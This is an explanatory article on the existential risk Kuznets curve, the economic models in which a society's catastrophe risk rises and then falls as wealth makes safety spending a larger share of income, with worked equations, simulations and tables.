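# The existential risk Kuznets curve, and whether safety spending rises with wealth

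## What is the existential risk Kuznets curve?

The existential risk Kuznets curve is a proposed pattern in which a society's risk of destroying itself first rises and then falls as it becomes richer and more technologically advanced. New technology makes a society more dangerous, since the knowledge that yields vaccines can also yield engineered pathogens, but it also makes people richer, and richer people will pay more to be safe. On the proposed curve, the growing danger dominates early and the growing willingness to pay dominates later. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell developed the idea in a series of economics papers that began in 2019. The curve comes from their mathematical models and nobody has measured it, because human extinction has never happened and could happen only once.

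### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The *hazard rate*, written δ, is the probability of such a catastrophe per unit of time, given that civilisation has survived so far. They count only catastrophes that people cause. Natural ones appear far rarer. They cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural rate is below one in 870,000 a year.

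*Cumulative risk*, written X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The probability of long-run survival, S, follows from it:

S = e^(−X)

Cumulative risk, X, is a running total that can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. If X is infinite, the probability that civilisation lasts, S, is zero.

A constant hazard rate fails that test, however low it is, because the total keeps growing and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example has a present-day rate of roughly 0.1% a year, which they match to a figure Nicholas Stern used in a 2007 review of the economics of climate change. If that rate stayed constant, the total after 1,000 years would be 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the chance of having survived would be e^(−1), or about 37%. After 10,000 years the total would be 10 and the chance about 1 in 22,000.

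If the hazard rate starts at the same 0.1% but falls by 1% of its value each year, the yearly risks add up to 0.1 over all future time. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls fast enough. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% a year, halves after 100 years, and is down to a third of its starting level after 200 and a quarter after 300, continuing in that pattern. The chance of surviving a million years is then about 40%, but the cumulative hazard still grows without limit, so long-run survival is impossible. Much of the mathematics of the curve concerns whether the hazard rate falls fast enough to keep that total finite. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own example, the hazard rate rises for about another 25 years before it starts to fall, and the chance of long-run survival from today is about 65%. They chose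 several of the numbers to make the illustration clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

### Where the name comes from

The Kuznets curve was originally about income inequality, not extinction. The environmental economist David Stern explains in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2003) that the name comes from Simon Kuznets's 1955 hypothesis that inequality first rises and then falls as an economy develops.

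Environmental economists borrowed the shape in the 1990s. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger were studying the North American Free Trade Agreement, whose critics feared that growth would damage Mexico's environment. They compared air pollution in cities around the world with income per person and found that concentrations of several pollutants peaked at roughly Mexico's income at the time. Stern (2015), in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, writes that the World Bank's *World Development Report* of 1992 popularised the finding, and he considers most estimates of the curve statistically fragile.

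In a 1998 model, the economist Nancy Stokey showed that pollution can follow an upside-down U as people get richer if the *marginal utility of consumption*, the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption, falls quickly. Once another car or holiday adds little, cleaner air is worth more than the consumption given up for it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) applies similar reasoning to catastrophes that would end civilisation, but notes that pollution subtracts something from well-being each year, while an existential catastrophe removes all of it for good. A country can enjoy cleaner air after its pollution peaks, however bad the peak was, but a society must survive the peak in existential risk to benefit from the decline. Its chance of surviving depends on the total risk over time, which is the area under the curve.

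### The time of perils

The curve is a possible explanation for the "time of perils", an older idea that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have each argued for this idea. Trammell and Aschenbrenner summarised it at an economics conference in January 2025, saying that technology has raised the risk of existential catastrophe and that civilisation will either secure its stability or perish in this one period of history.

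The value of preventing a catastrophe depends heavily on whether the danger is temporary. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year for ever, civilisation can expect to last another 1,000 years on average, so preventing a catastrophe this year adds only that much expected future. The philosopher David Thorstad builds on this point in *High risk, low reward*, arguing that a high estimate of existential risk lowers the value of reducing it, across a range of assumptions. Someone who believes both that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically important therefore needs a reason to expect the risk to drop.

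People have proposed several reasons why existential risk might eventually fall. Parfit thought that humanity's descendants might spread through the galaxy, beyond the reach of any single disaster. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes a newer version, in which an AI system that reliably shares human aims would protect civilisation against later threats. In the Kuznets curve explanation, risk falls because people get richer and spend some of the gain on staying alive, even if they have ordinary impatience about the future. This doesn't depend on space settlement or on AI that shares human aims.

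According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum digest of the paper, Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils but does not accept it. He objects that Aschenbrenner's early model ties risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from advancing technology. A society could limit its consumption and still learn how to build a dangerous weapon. Trammell and Aschenbrenner later revised the model so that technology directly raises the hazard rate, and they believe the new version withstands the criticism.

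### From the 2019 draft to the current version

Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, dated his first draft 2 September 2019. In its model, a society divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety, and the hazard rate depends on how much of each it produces. The hazard rate follows an upside-down U only for moderate parameter values. If risk grows too steeply with the size of the economy and research yields diminishing returns too quickly, no policy can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

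The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford published Aschenbrenner (2020), *Existential risk and growth*, as a working paper. The same year he wrote a popular account for the magazine *Works in Progress*, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted under the title *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020). He described the mechanism in his introduction to the essay: poor people cannot attend to much beyond their own livelihoods, and as they grow richer they begin to care about the environment and risks to life.

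In the discussion of the draft under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive states to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly caution in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a lack of coordination could prevent the curve from arising.

Trammell, who had mentored Aschenbrenner on the draft, joined as co-author for a rewrite in 2024. The abstract of the Global Priorities Institute version uses the phrase "existential risk Kuznets curve". The rewrite uses a simpler model, in which technology advances at a given pace and an imagined *planner* decides how much consumption the whole society gives up for safety at each moment.

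According to the 2024 abstracts, faster technological development typically lowers the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. In the 23 December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) instead describe a growth rate that minimises risk, which they say is typically above zero and may be high. This wording allows that growth could be too fast. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a later version dated 5 January 2026.

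### Amount, share and risk

The claim that richer societies take more care can mean that safety spending rises, that the *safety share* rises, or that the hazard rate falls. The safety share is the fraction of possible consumption that a society gives up for safety. It includes spending on things like pandemic detection and the consumption people forgo when a government bans a risky technology.

Safety spending and its share of the economy can move in opposite directions. If an economy grows from 100 to 400 while its safety spending grows from 1 to 2, spending doubles but falls from 1% to 0.5% of the economy.

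The share spent on safety also doesn't determine by itself whether risk rises or falls. In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, the hazard rate is proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), where C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods, and the exponents ε and β measure how strongly each affects risk. If consumption and safety output both double while the safety share stays fixed, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). With ε = 1 and β = 2, it halves, though nobody has become more cautious. With ε = 1 and β = 0.5, it rises by 41% with each doubling, even as safety spending grows without limit.

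A rising safety share does not guarantee survival. In the 2024 model, long-run survival is possible only if γ, the *curvature of utility*, is above 1. γ measures how fast marginal utility falls, so a 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by about γ%. The planner's safety share approaches 100% whatever the value of γ, and total consumption still grows, because technology raises potential consumption faster than the planner reduces the share consumed.

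| Case | Safety spending | Safety share | Hazard rate in the long run | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, β above ε (Aschenbrenner, 2019) | Grows | Constant | Falls to zero | Possible |
| Fixed share, ε above β (same draft) | Grows | Constant | Rises without limit | Impossible |
| Planner, γ below 1 (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) | Grows | Approaches 100% | Settles above zero | Impossible |
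| Planner, γ equal to 1 (same model) | Grows | Approaches 100% | Falls, but too slowly | Impossible |
| Planner, γ above 1 (same model) | Grows | Approaches 100% | Falls fast enough | Possible |

Safety spending grows in every row, so growth in spending cannot by itself tell an observer which case a society is in.

### Why people ask the question of AI developers

Aschenbrenner listed powerful AI among the possible catastrophes in the first sentence of his 2019 abstract. Since then, revenues have grown very fast at the companies that build the most capable systems. If greater wealth leads to more caution, these companies are a natural place to look for it, because they earn their money from the technology people fear. In the April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner call global efforts on AI safety insufficient for the scale and urgency of the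 risk.

In public debate, people already discuss AI safety spending as a share of total resources. Gan recounts that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Gan extends the comparison with the growth models by treating a developer's computing power as the resource to be divided. Customers' use of the AI models takes the place of consumption, and chips assigned to safety research cannot serve customers or train a stronger model. In his scenario, the developer's computing power doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share for safety also doubles in size. The chance of catastrophe is still 75% over the 18 months it takes AI to advance from automating programming to outclassing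 top human experts. Gan based that figure on risk judgments rather than data, but the arithmetic of the shares would be the same at any level of risk.

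## Why would a richer society give a larger share of its income to safety?

People can spend their income on consumption now or on improving their chances of being alive to consume later. As they get richer, each extra unit of consumption adds less to their well-being, so they lose less by giving one up. Extra years of life don't become less valuable in the same way, because a year in comfort is at least as good as a year in poverty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety "a luxury", which in economics means something that takes a rising share of people's spending as they get richer. Safety is a luxury only if the value of staying alive grows faster than income.

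### The spending condition

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) models society as a single person who divides income between consumption, C, and safety spending, M. A catastrophe may strike once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. Its probability over the whole period, δ, falls as M rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life has a discounted value of V, measured in units of well-being.

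At the best division, the last dollar does equal good in either use. Spent on consumption, it adds the marginal utility of consumption, u′(C). Spent on safety, it lowers the probability of death by a small amount, −δ′(M), and so saves that fraction of V:

u′(C) = −δ′(M) × V

Multiplying both sides by M and dividing them by u′(C) × C turns this into a statement about shares:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V / (u′(C) × C)

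Here s is the safety share, so the left side is safety spending relative to consumption. The right side is the product of three things:

- η, the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%.
- δ, the risk that remains.
- V / (u′(C) × C), the value of remaining life in years of current consumption. Dividing by marginal utility converts well-being into dollars, and dividing by C converts dollars into years of consumption.

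US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so remaining life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, safety spending should be 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of consumption.

If the effectiveness of safety spending and the level of risk stay fixed, the share of income spent on safety rises only when the value of remaining life rises relative to consumption. If income and the dollar value of life both doubled, the share would not change.

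Jones counts only the person's own remaining life. Anyone who also cares about future generations can add those generations' well-being to V, which raises the share of income spent on safety but leaves the form of the condition unchanged.

### What is a year of life worth?

In most of economics only marginal utility matters, and adding a constant to utility changes no decision. Decisions about survival are an exception, because they depend on how much better it is to be alive than dead. Suppose that death has a utility of zero, and choose units so that living with a consumption of 1 is exactly as bad as death. A standard utility function is then

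u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the curvature of utility. When γ is 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of C. A year of life is worth u(C) in well-being, which equals u/(u′C) years of consumption. Since marginal utility is C^(−γ), this works out as

u / (u′C) = (C^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ − 1)

When γ = 2, a consumption of 4 gives a utility of 0.75 and a marginal utility of 1/16, so a year of life is worth 0.75 / (4/16) = 3 years of consumption. At a consumption of 8, utility is 0.875 and marginal utility is 1/64, so a year of life is worth 7 years of consumption. Doubling consumption makes each year of life only about 17% better, but it cuts the marginal utility of consumption by three-quarters. The dollar value of a year of life therefore rises mainly because an extra dollar adds much less well-being.

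The table gives the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The percentages in brackets are the safety shares implied by the spending condition, assuming the person has 40 years left at steady consumption, a risk of 1%, an η of 0.1 and no discounting.

| Curvature of utility | C = 2 | C = 4 | C = 8 | Limit as C grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 1 (3.8%) | 3 (10.7%) | 7 (21.9%) | No limit (100%) |
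| γ = 1 | 0.69 (2.7%) | 1.39 (5.3%) | 2.08 (7.7%) | No limit (100%) |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.59 (2.3%) | 1 (3.8%) | 1.29 (4.9%) | 2 (7.4%) |

A value of 7 means that a person would give up about 7% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing a year of life. These values apply to small risks, so a 7 doesn't mean that someone would give up seven years' income for one more year of life.

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. Someone close to the ceiling can gain very little from consuming more each day but a lot from having more days. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010), an early draft of an article on dangerous technologies, gives the example of a person who already eats sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack, and gains little by having it for breakfast too.

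When γ is exactly 1, utility has no upper limit, but a year of life still becomes more valuable relative to consumption. Its value rises by 0.69 years of consumption each time consumption doubles. When γ is below 1, the value of a year of life eventually grows only in proportion to consumption, so the safety share levels off. The small rise in the bottom row comes from the assumption that a consumption of 1 is as bad as death. If only zero consumption were that bad, a year of life would be worth 2 years of consumption at every level of income.

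### A model of health spending

Health care is a familiar way of buying survival. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, published in 2007, asked how much of its resources a society should devote to it as incomes grow. In their basic model, everyone faces the same risk of death at every age, so lifetime well-being is simply life expectancy multiplied by u(C). The best health share satisfies

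s / (1 − s) = η × u / (u′C)

where η is now the percentage rise in life expectancy from a 1% rise in health spending. The value of a year of life from the table appears again on the right.

Health spending has diminishing returns, so η falls as spending grows. The health share rises only if the value of a year of life, relative to consumption, grows faster than η falls. To find out which effect is stronger, Hall and Jones built a fuller model with 20 age groups and fitted it to American data on mortality and health spending from 1950 to 2000. They assumed that medical technology and the growing share of resources for health together caused two-thirds of the fall in mortality from causes other than accidents and homicides, and that other factors, such as education and less smoking, caused the rest.

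Hall and Jones found that health spending was far more effective for some age groups than for others. They measured health as the inverse of the death rate. A 1% increase in health inputs raised this measure by 0.25% to 0.40% for the very young and the middle-aged, but by only about 0.04% for the oldest group.

For their main projection, they set γ at 2 and the value of a statistical life at $3 million for people in their late thirties, at a time when published estimates of that value ranged from about $2 million to $9 million. They assumed income per person would grow by 2.31% a year, its historical average. In most of their projections, the optimal share of income spent on health exceeds 30% by 2050, compared with an actual share of about 15% in 2000. The 2050 share ranges from 23% to 45% across all their projections.

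The value of a statistical life mostly affects how high the best share is, while γ determines how steeply it climbs. Raising the value to $5 million puts the best share at 28% in 2000, nearly double what Americans actually spent. A γ above 1 is not enough by itself to make the share rise. With γ at 1.01, the best share falls over time, because the value of a year of life rises too slowly relative to consumption to offset the diminishing returns to health care.

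These projections show what a planner would choose for the whole society. The actual American share roughly tripled between 1950 and 2000, which fits the model but also explanations that stress health insurance or new medical technology.

### Giving up risky research

A society can also buy safety by forgoing a technology. Jones (2013), in a later draft of *Life and Growth*, starts with what he calls a "Russian roulette" model. Each generation decides whether to do research. With probability 1 − π the research succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction g. With probability π it kills everyone in that generation. When g is small, research is worth the risk if

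g > π / (1 − π) × u / (u′C)

Whether a gamble is worth taking again depends on the value of a year of life, which rises with income, so the same gamble can be good for a poor generation and bad for a rich one.

Suppose successful research raises consumption by 2% and the chance of disaster is 0.1%. Under the utility function above, research stops being worthwhile once a year of life is worth about 20 years of consumption. If a consumption level of 1 is as bad as death, society reaches that point at a consumption of about 21 with γ = 2, at about 400 million with γ = 1, and never with γ = 0.5.

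These stopping points lead to very different chances of survival. For a society that starts with a consumption of 2, a γ of 2 means it does about 120 rounds of research before it stops, with about an 89% chance of avoiding disaster during them. If γ is 1, it does about 960 rounds, and its chance is about 38%. If γ is 0.5, it continues until a disaster happens.

In the 2010 draft, Jones lets each generation choose how fast to grow instead of making an all-or-nothing choice. Faster growth brings a higher death rate. If γ is at least 1, growth gradually slows to zero. He notes that the death rate could represent a separate risk to each person, as with asbestos or lead paint, or a single risk to everyone at once.

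The roulette model leaves out research that saves lives. Jones adds it in a second model, where scientists and workers divide their time between consumption goods and life-saving goods such as medicines, seatbelts and pollution scrubbers. The death rate is H^(−β), where H is the amount of life-saving goods per person and β measures how well they work. The best split follows the same rule as before, with the ratio of safety work to consumption work equal to β × the death rate × the value of remaining life in years of consumption.

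As society gets richer in this model, the value of life rises, but the death rate falls, so there are fewer deaths to prevent. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the rising value of life outweighs the falling death rate, and the share of work that goes to safety approaches 100%. If γ is less than 1 + β, the share shrinks towards zero, even if γ is above 1. The share settles somewhere in between only if γ equals 1 + β.

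Jones roughly estimates β from American data. Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted mortality fell by 1.2% a year while health spending, after inflation, rose by 4.1% a year. If health spending caused the whole decline, β is 1.2 / 4.1, or about 0.29, and γ must exceed about 1.3 for the safety share to rise. Other things also reduced mortality, so this estimate of β is too high, and a lower β would bring the threshold closer to 1.

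Consumption keeps growing in this second model, but more slowly than it could. Jones calculates that with γ between 1.5 and 2, its long-run growth rate is 33% to 79% of the feasible rate, depending on the other parameters. Consumption growth stops altogether in the roulette model because research itself creates the danger, and the only way to avoid that danger is to stop doing research. In the published article, Jones (2016) again concludes that the best rate of consumption growth may be well below the feasible rate.

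### How fast does marginal utility fall?

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, calls this reallocation a "pivot to safety" and notes that its size depends strongly on how quickly marginal utility falls, which γ measures. Economists infer γ from how people save, how much they work and what return they demand for holding risky investments. Hall and Jones cite research on all three to support a value of about 2. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, report that research in finance and macroeconomics puts γ between 2 and 5.

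Evidence on saving is more mixed. In the standard utility function, 1/γ measures how readily people shift consumption from one year to another when interest rates change. Robert Hall estimated in 1988 that 1/γ was well below 1, which implies a γ well above 1, and several later studies produced similar estimates. But Jones also cites studies by Vissing-Jorgensen and Attanasio (2003) and Gruber (2006) that found 1/γ above 1, which would put γ below 1.

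The disagreement may arise partly because these models use γ to represent both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. In real people, the two may differ. Some economists use more general utility functions that separate them.

A more direct test is to ask how the value of a statistical life changes with income. The dollar value of a year of life is u/u′. When consumption rises by 1%, utility rises by (u′C/u)% and marginal utility falls by γ%, so

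income elasticity of the value of life = γ + u′C/u

The value of life grows faster than income only if its income elasticity is above 1. This elasticity equals γ plus u′C/u, so it is larger than γ whenever life is worth living, because u′C/u is then positive.

Costa and Kahn (2004) found that the value of life rose about twice as fast as income between 1940 and 1980, and Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2000) reported a similar result. An elasticity of 2 would put γ somewhat below 2. If a year of life is worth 3.5 years of consumption, a ratio Jones uses in a numerical example, γ is 2 − 1/3.5, or about 1.7.

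The most awkward finding for the theory comes from Viscusi and Aldy, who compared estimates from many studies in 2003 and found that the value of life has an income elasticity of only 0.5 to 0.6. If that is right, doubling a society's income raises the value of life by only 40% to 50%. Life then becomes less valuable relative to income, and the spending condition implies that the share spent on safety falls. Martin and Pindyck cite a 2005 analysis by Louis Kaplow, which found that an elasticity this low is inconsistent with γ above 1.

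Viscusi and Aldy's figure comes from differences between studies, while Costa and Kahn tracked changes over time. Changes over time are closer to the theory, which describes a single society growing richer. But Jones could cite only two studies of that kind, and every estimate of γ or the elasticity mentioned here is at least 20 years old.

The official value of life offers another rough check. If 40 remaining years are worth 180 years of consumption, each is worth about 4.5 years of consumption. With γ = 0.5, the utility function above can't give a value higher than 2. With γ = 2, it gives 4.5 if consumption is 5.5 times the level at which life is no better than death. For an American consuming $56,000 a year, that level would be about $10,000, which is hard to believe when billions of people live on less. With γ = 1, it would be about $600. The check therefore counts against a γ as low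 as 0.5, but it also casts doubt on combining γ = 2 with a $10 million value of life.

Most of this evidence supports a γ above 1, and much of it supports a value above Jones's threshold of about 1.3. But the low elasticity in Viscusi and Aldy's comparison leaves real doubt about both conclusions.

### Catastrophes that only cut consumption

Falling marginal utility raises the safety share only if the catastrophe destroys something that matters no less to people as they get richer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models disasters that destroy a fixed proportion of consumption but leave everyone alive. In its model, the share of consumption people would give up to prevent such a disaster is the same at every level of wealth, even when marginal utility falls quickly (γ well above 1).

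In a simplified example of theirs, consumption is C today and would be C at a later date, but a catastrophe will halve the later amount unless people prevent it. With γ = 2 and no discounting, utility is −1/C in each period. If the catastrophe happens, total well-being is −1/C − 2/C = −3/C. If people prevent it by giving up a fraction w of consumption in both periods, total well-being is −2 / ((1 − w)C). The two are equal when w is one-third, so that is the most people would give up. C cancels out, so the fraction would be the same for a society a thousand times richer.

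Losing half its consumption harms a rich society less than a poor one, but so does giving up a third to prevent that loss. The two effects cancel, so greater wealth alone doesn't change the share it would pay. The share might still rise over time if the society faced more threats. In the same example, if a second catastrophe would also halve later consumption, the society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent the first, rather than 33%. The second catastrophe would leave people poorer, so each remaining unit of consumption would matter more to them.

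The share can stay constant as wealth rises even in a model that includes deaths. In their 2020 paper, Martin and Pindyck study pandemics that kill people while leaving the survivors' consumption unchanged. They set the value of a statistical life at seven times lifetime consumption for everyone, rich or poor. With γ = 2, a death then does as much harm as losing 88% of consumption. Setting the value of a statistical life in proportion to consumption assumes an income elasticity of exactly 1, so the share people would pay again stays the same as they get richer. That share can still be large. Martin and Pindyck find that people would give up more than 10% of their consumption every year to prevent major pandemics.

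Martin and Pindyck say their simplification would be a problem if they wanted to study how the value of health care changes with income, as Hall and Jones did. They justify the simplification partly by noting that when people die, their wealth passes to their children or others, so some of its value survives them. That reasoning suits a pandemic that kills a small part of the population, but not human extinction, which would leave nobody to inherit.

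## How can rising safety spending make risk rise first and then fall?

In the 2024 model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, each improvement in technology makes society richer and more dangerous. At first the planner's best choice is to spend nothing on safety, so risk rises with technology. Later, when people are richer and the danger is greater, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and risk falls. In a smoother version of the model, safety spending rises from the beginning, but for a while it grows too slowly to offset the new dangers.

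### Technology, consumption and danger

The technology level, A, is the most that society could consume if it took no precautions. It grows at a constant rate g. The planner chooses x, the fraction of this maximum that people actually consume:

C = A × x

The safety share is therefore 1 − x. The hazard rate depends on the technology level and on the planner's choice:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. A 1% improvement in technology raises the hazard rate by about α% if x stays the same, and a 1% cut in x lowers it by about β% if technology stays the same. All the risk in this formula is *state risk*, meaning risk that a technology poses for as long as it exists.

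The results depend on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume about α and β:

- **α is above 0.** Better technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. They want to show that good policy can make survival possible even if technology never becomes safer by itself.
- **β is above 1.** Precautions have diminishing returns. With β = 2, giving up the first tenth of possible consumption removes 19% of the risk, while giving up the last tenth removes only 1%.
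- **β is above α.** Society can use new technology to reduce risk without consuming any less than before.

The assumption that β is above α matters most. Since x equals C/A, the hazard rate is also

δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β

If consumption stays constant while technology improves, risk falls only when β is greater than α. Suppose α = 1 and β = 2, and technology doubles. If society keeps consumption the same and puts the whole gain into safety, x halves. The better technology doubles the risk, but halving x divides it by four, so overall the risk halves. If α were 3, the same policy would double the risk.

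When β is no greater than α, society can reduce risk only by consuming less, and it can drive the risk to zero only by driving consumption to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that as another way of destroying civilisation, so they rule the case out by assumption.

The planner uses the utility function from the previous section, with curvature γ, and discounts future well-being at a rate ρ. The value of civilisation, v, is the total discounted well-being the planner expects from now on, allowing for the chance that a catastrophe cuts it short. The planner needs no special concern for distant generations. At a discount rate of 2% a year, well-being a century from now counts for about 14% as much as well-being today.

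### When the planner starts paying for safety

Suppose the planner cuts consumption by 1%. People lose 1% of C × u′(C), which equals 1% of C^(1−γ). In return, the hazard rate falls by β%, which saves β% of δ × v. At the best policy, these are equal:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

This is the model's first-order condition, which holds when no small change in policy would make things better. It is Jones's spending condition in another form. Dividing both sides by C^(1−γ) shows that, at the best policy, the effectiveness of safety times the risk times the value of the future (in years of consumption) equals 1.

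In a poor society with primitive technology, the left side is larger than the right even if nobody gives up any consumption. People need almost everything they can produce, and there is little risk to remove. The planner would like to raise consumption further, but x can't exceed 1, so the best choice is x = 1. This remains true as long as

A^(−(α+γ−1)) ≥ δ̄ × β × v

As technology improves, the left side shrinks. The right side grows because better technology lets a society consume more at the same level of risk, which makes the future more valuable. The two sides are equal at a single date, t*.

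Before t*, x stays at 1, consumption grows at the rate g and the hazard rate grows at α × g. After t*, the planner chooses

x = (δ̄ × β × A^(α+γ−1) × v)^(−1/(β+γ−1))

The exponent on the bracket is negative, so x falls as technology and the value of civilisation rise.

### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the path with ρ = 0.02, γ = 1.5, g = 0.02, α = 1, β = 2 and δ̄ = 0.00012, with technology starting at A = 2. The first year could stand for 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 would then be the present.

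The values of ρ, γ and g are central estimates from macroeconomics. The starting level of technology is set so that a year of life today is worth about four years of consumption, close to a recent American estimate of five. The remaining values produce the hazard rate of about 0.1% today and the peak near year 100.

With these numbers, the planner has no reason to spend on safety in 1949. The benefit of giving up 1% of consumption would be only about 3% of the cost. By 2024 the benefit has grown to about 45% of the cost, which is still too little. The two become equal around 2049, and the planner starts to give up consumption. Solving the model gives this path:

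| Year | Possible consumption (A) | Share consumed (x) | Actual consumption (C) | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 2024 | 9 | 100% | 9 | 0.11% |
| 2049 | 15 | 100% | 15 | 0.18% |
| 2149 | 109 | 29% | 32 | 0.11% |
| 2349 | 5,960 | 2.5% | 149 | 0.04% |

In 2149, people give up 71% of what they could consume and still consume about three and a half times as much as in 2024. But the hazard rate has only just returned to its 2024 level, after rising for 25 years and then falling for a century.

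The 65% chance of long-run survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.43 from 2024 onwards. The last 25 years before the peak contribute only about 8% of that total, and about a quarter comes after 2349, when the hazard rate is less than half what it is now. In this example, the chance of survival depends much more on how fast risk falls after the peak than on the years of rising risk still to come.

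### Why survival requires γ above 1

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Proposition 1 describes the whole curve. Before t*, nobody gives up consumption and the hazard rate rises. Long after t*, if γ is above 1, each quantity changes at a steady rate:

- x falls at the rate g × (α + γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1).
- Consumption grows at the rate g × (β − α) / (β + γ − 1).
- The hazard rate falls at the rate g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1).

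In the simulation, these come to 1.2%, 0.8% and 0.4% a year. Technology grows by 2% a year, so consumption grows at less than half the rate it could.

The discount rate ρ does not appear in any of these formulas. An impatient planner values the future less, so starts spending on safety later and accepts more risk at each date. But the hazard rate eventually falls just as fast as under a patient planner.

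Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1, by a corollary to Proposition 1. This follows from the first-order condition, C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v.

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so the value of civilisation does too. In the simulation, v never exceeds 100. As consumption grows, C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero while v levels off, so the hazard rate must also shrink towards zero. It falls exponentially, which keeps the total risk finite.

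When γ is below 1, utility has no upper limit. The value of civilisation eventually grows in proportion to C^(1−γ), so both sides of the condition grow together and the hazard rate settles at a constant. People have more to lose each year, but extra consumption still benefits them enough to justify the same risk.

When γ is exactly 1, the left side is always 1. The value of civilisation grows in a straight line over time, and the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years since the start. With the simulation's other numbers, the hazard rate approaches 1/t. The risk then adds up to about 0.69 between years 1,000 and 2,000, and to the same amount between years 2,000 and 4,000, so the chance of survival halves every time t doubles.

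The table shows what happens in the long run when γ varies and the simulation's other values stay the same.

| γ | Yearly change in share consumed (x) | Yearly change in consumption | Hazard rate | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0% | +1.0% | Settles at 0.5% a year | Impossible |
| 1 | −1.0% | +1.0% | Approaches 1/t | Impossible |
| 1.5 | −1.2% | +0.8% | Falls 0.4% a year | Possible |
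| 2 | −1.3% | +0.7% | Falls 0.7% a year | Possible |
| 3 | −1.5% | +0.5% | Falls 1.0% a year | Possible |

A rise in the share of resources spent on safety therefore does not prove that risk is falling. That share would rise at similar speeds in societies with γ = 0.5 and γ = 1.5. Yet the society with γ = 0.5 would face a hazard rate of 0.5% a year forever, about five times today's assumed level, and could expect to last around 200 years.

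The safety share can also approach 100% in a doomed society whose γ is well above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a hazard rate equal to A × x, so that α and β are both 1 and risk is proportional to consumption. The planner eventually holds consumption steady, giving up all the gains from new technology. The hazard rate then stays steady too, so a catastrophe is certain in the end.

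### The years of zero spending

In the simulation, society spends nothing on safety for 100 years while risk grows more than sevenfold. Risk then starts to fall as soon as spending begins. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature "potentially unappealing" because it fits the past century badly. They think the hazard rate has probably risen over that time, but spending on existential safety has also risen, from almost nothing. Nancy Stokey's pollution model has the same feature.

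The years of zero spending come from the shape of the hazard formula near x = 1. When β = 2, giving up the first 0.1% of consumption lowers risk by only about 0.2%. If that isn't worth the cost, the planner spends nothing. A real society would probably start with precautions that remove a lot of risk for very little money.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore multiply the hazard rate by an extra term:

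(1 − (1 − x)^ε) / x

Here ε is between 0.5 and 1, and they use 0.6. Giving up the first 0.1% of consumption now lowers risk by about 1.7%, and giving up the first 1% lowers it by about 7%. Because the very first precautions remove extremely large amounts of risk per dollar, some spending is worthwhile as soon as civilisation is worth preserving.

On the new path, the safety share rises gently from the start. The hazard rate also rises at first, because technology creates danger faster than the planner adds precautions, and then turns smoothly downwards. When x is close to zero, the extra term is nearly constant, so the long-run rates of change in Proposition 1 stay the same.

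This version of the model is closer to what people usually mean when they say that risk can rise and then fall while safety spending grows. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner had to choose the curve's shape carefully. If early precautions are effective over too wide a range, risk falls from the beginning. With other shapes, the planner makes large sacrifices almost at once. Their smoothed curve shows that spending and risk can rise together under a sensible planner, but not that they must.

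### Estimating the effect of safety spending

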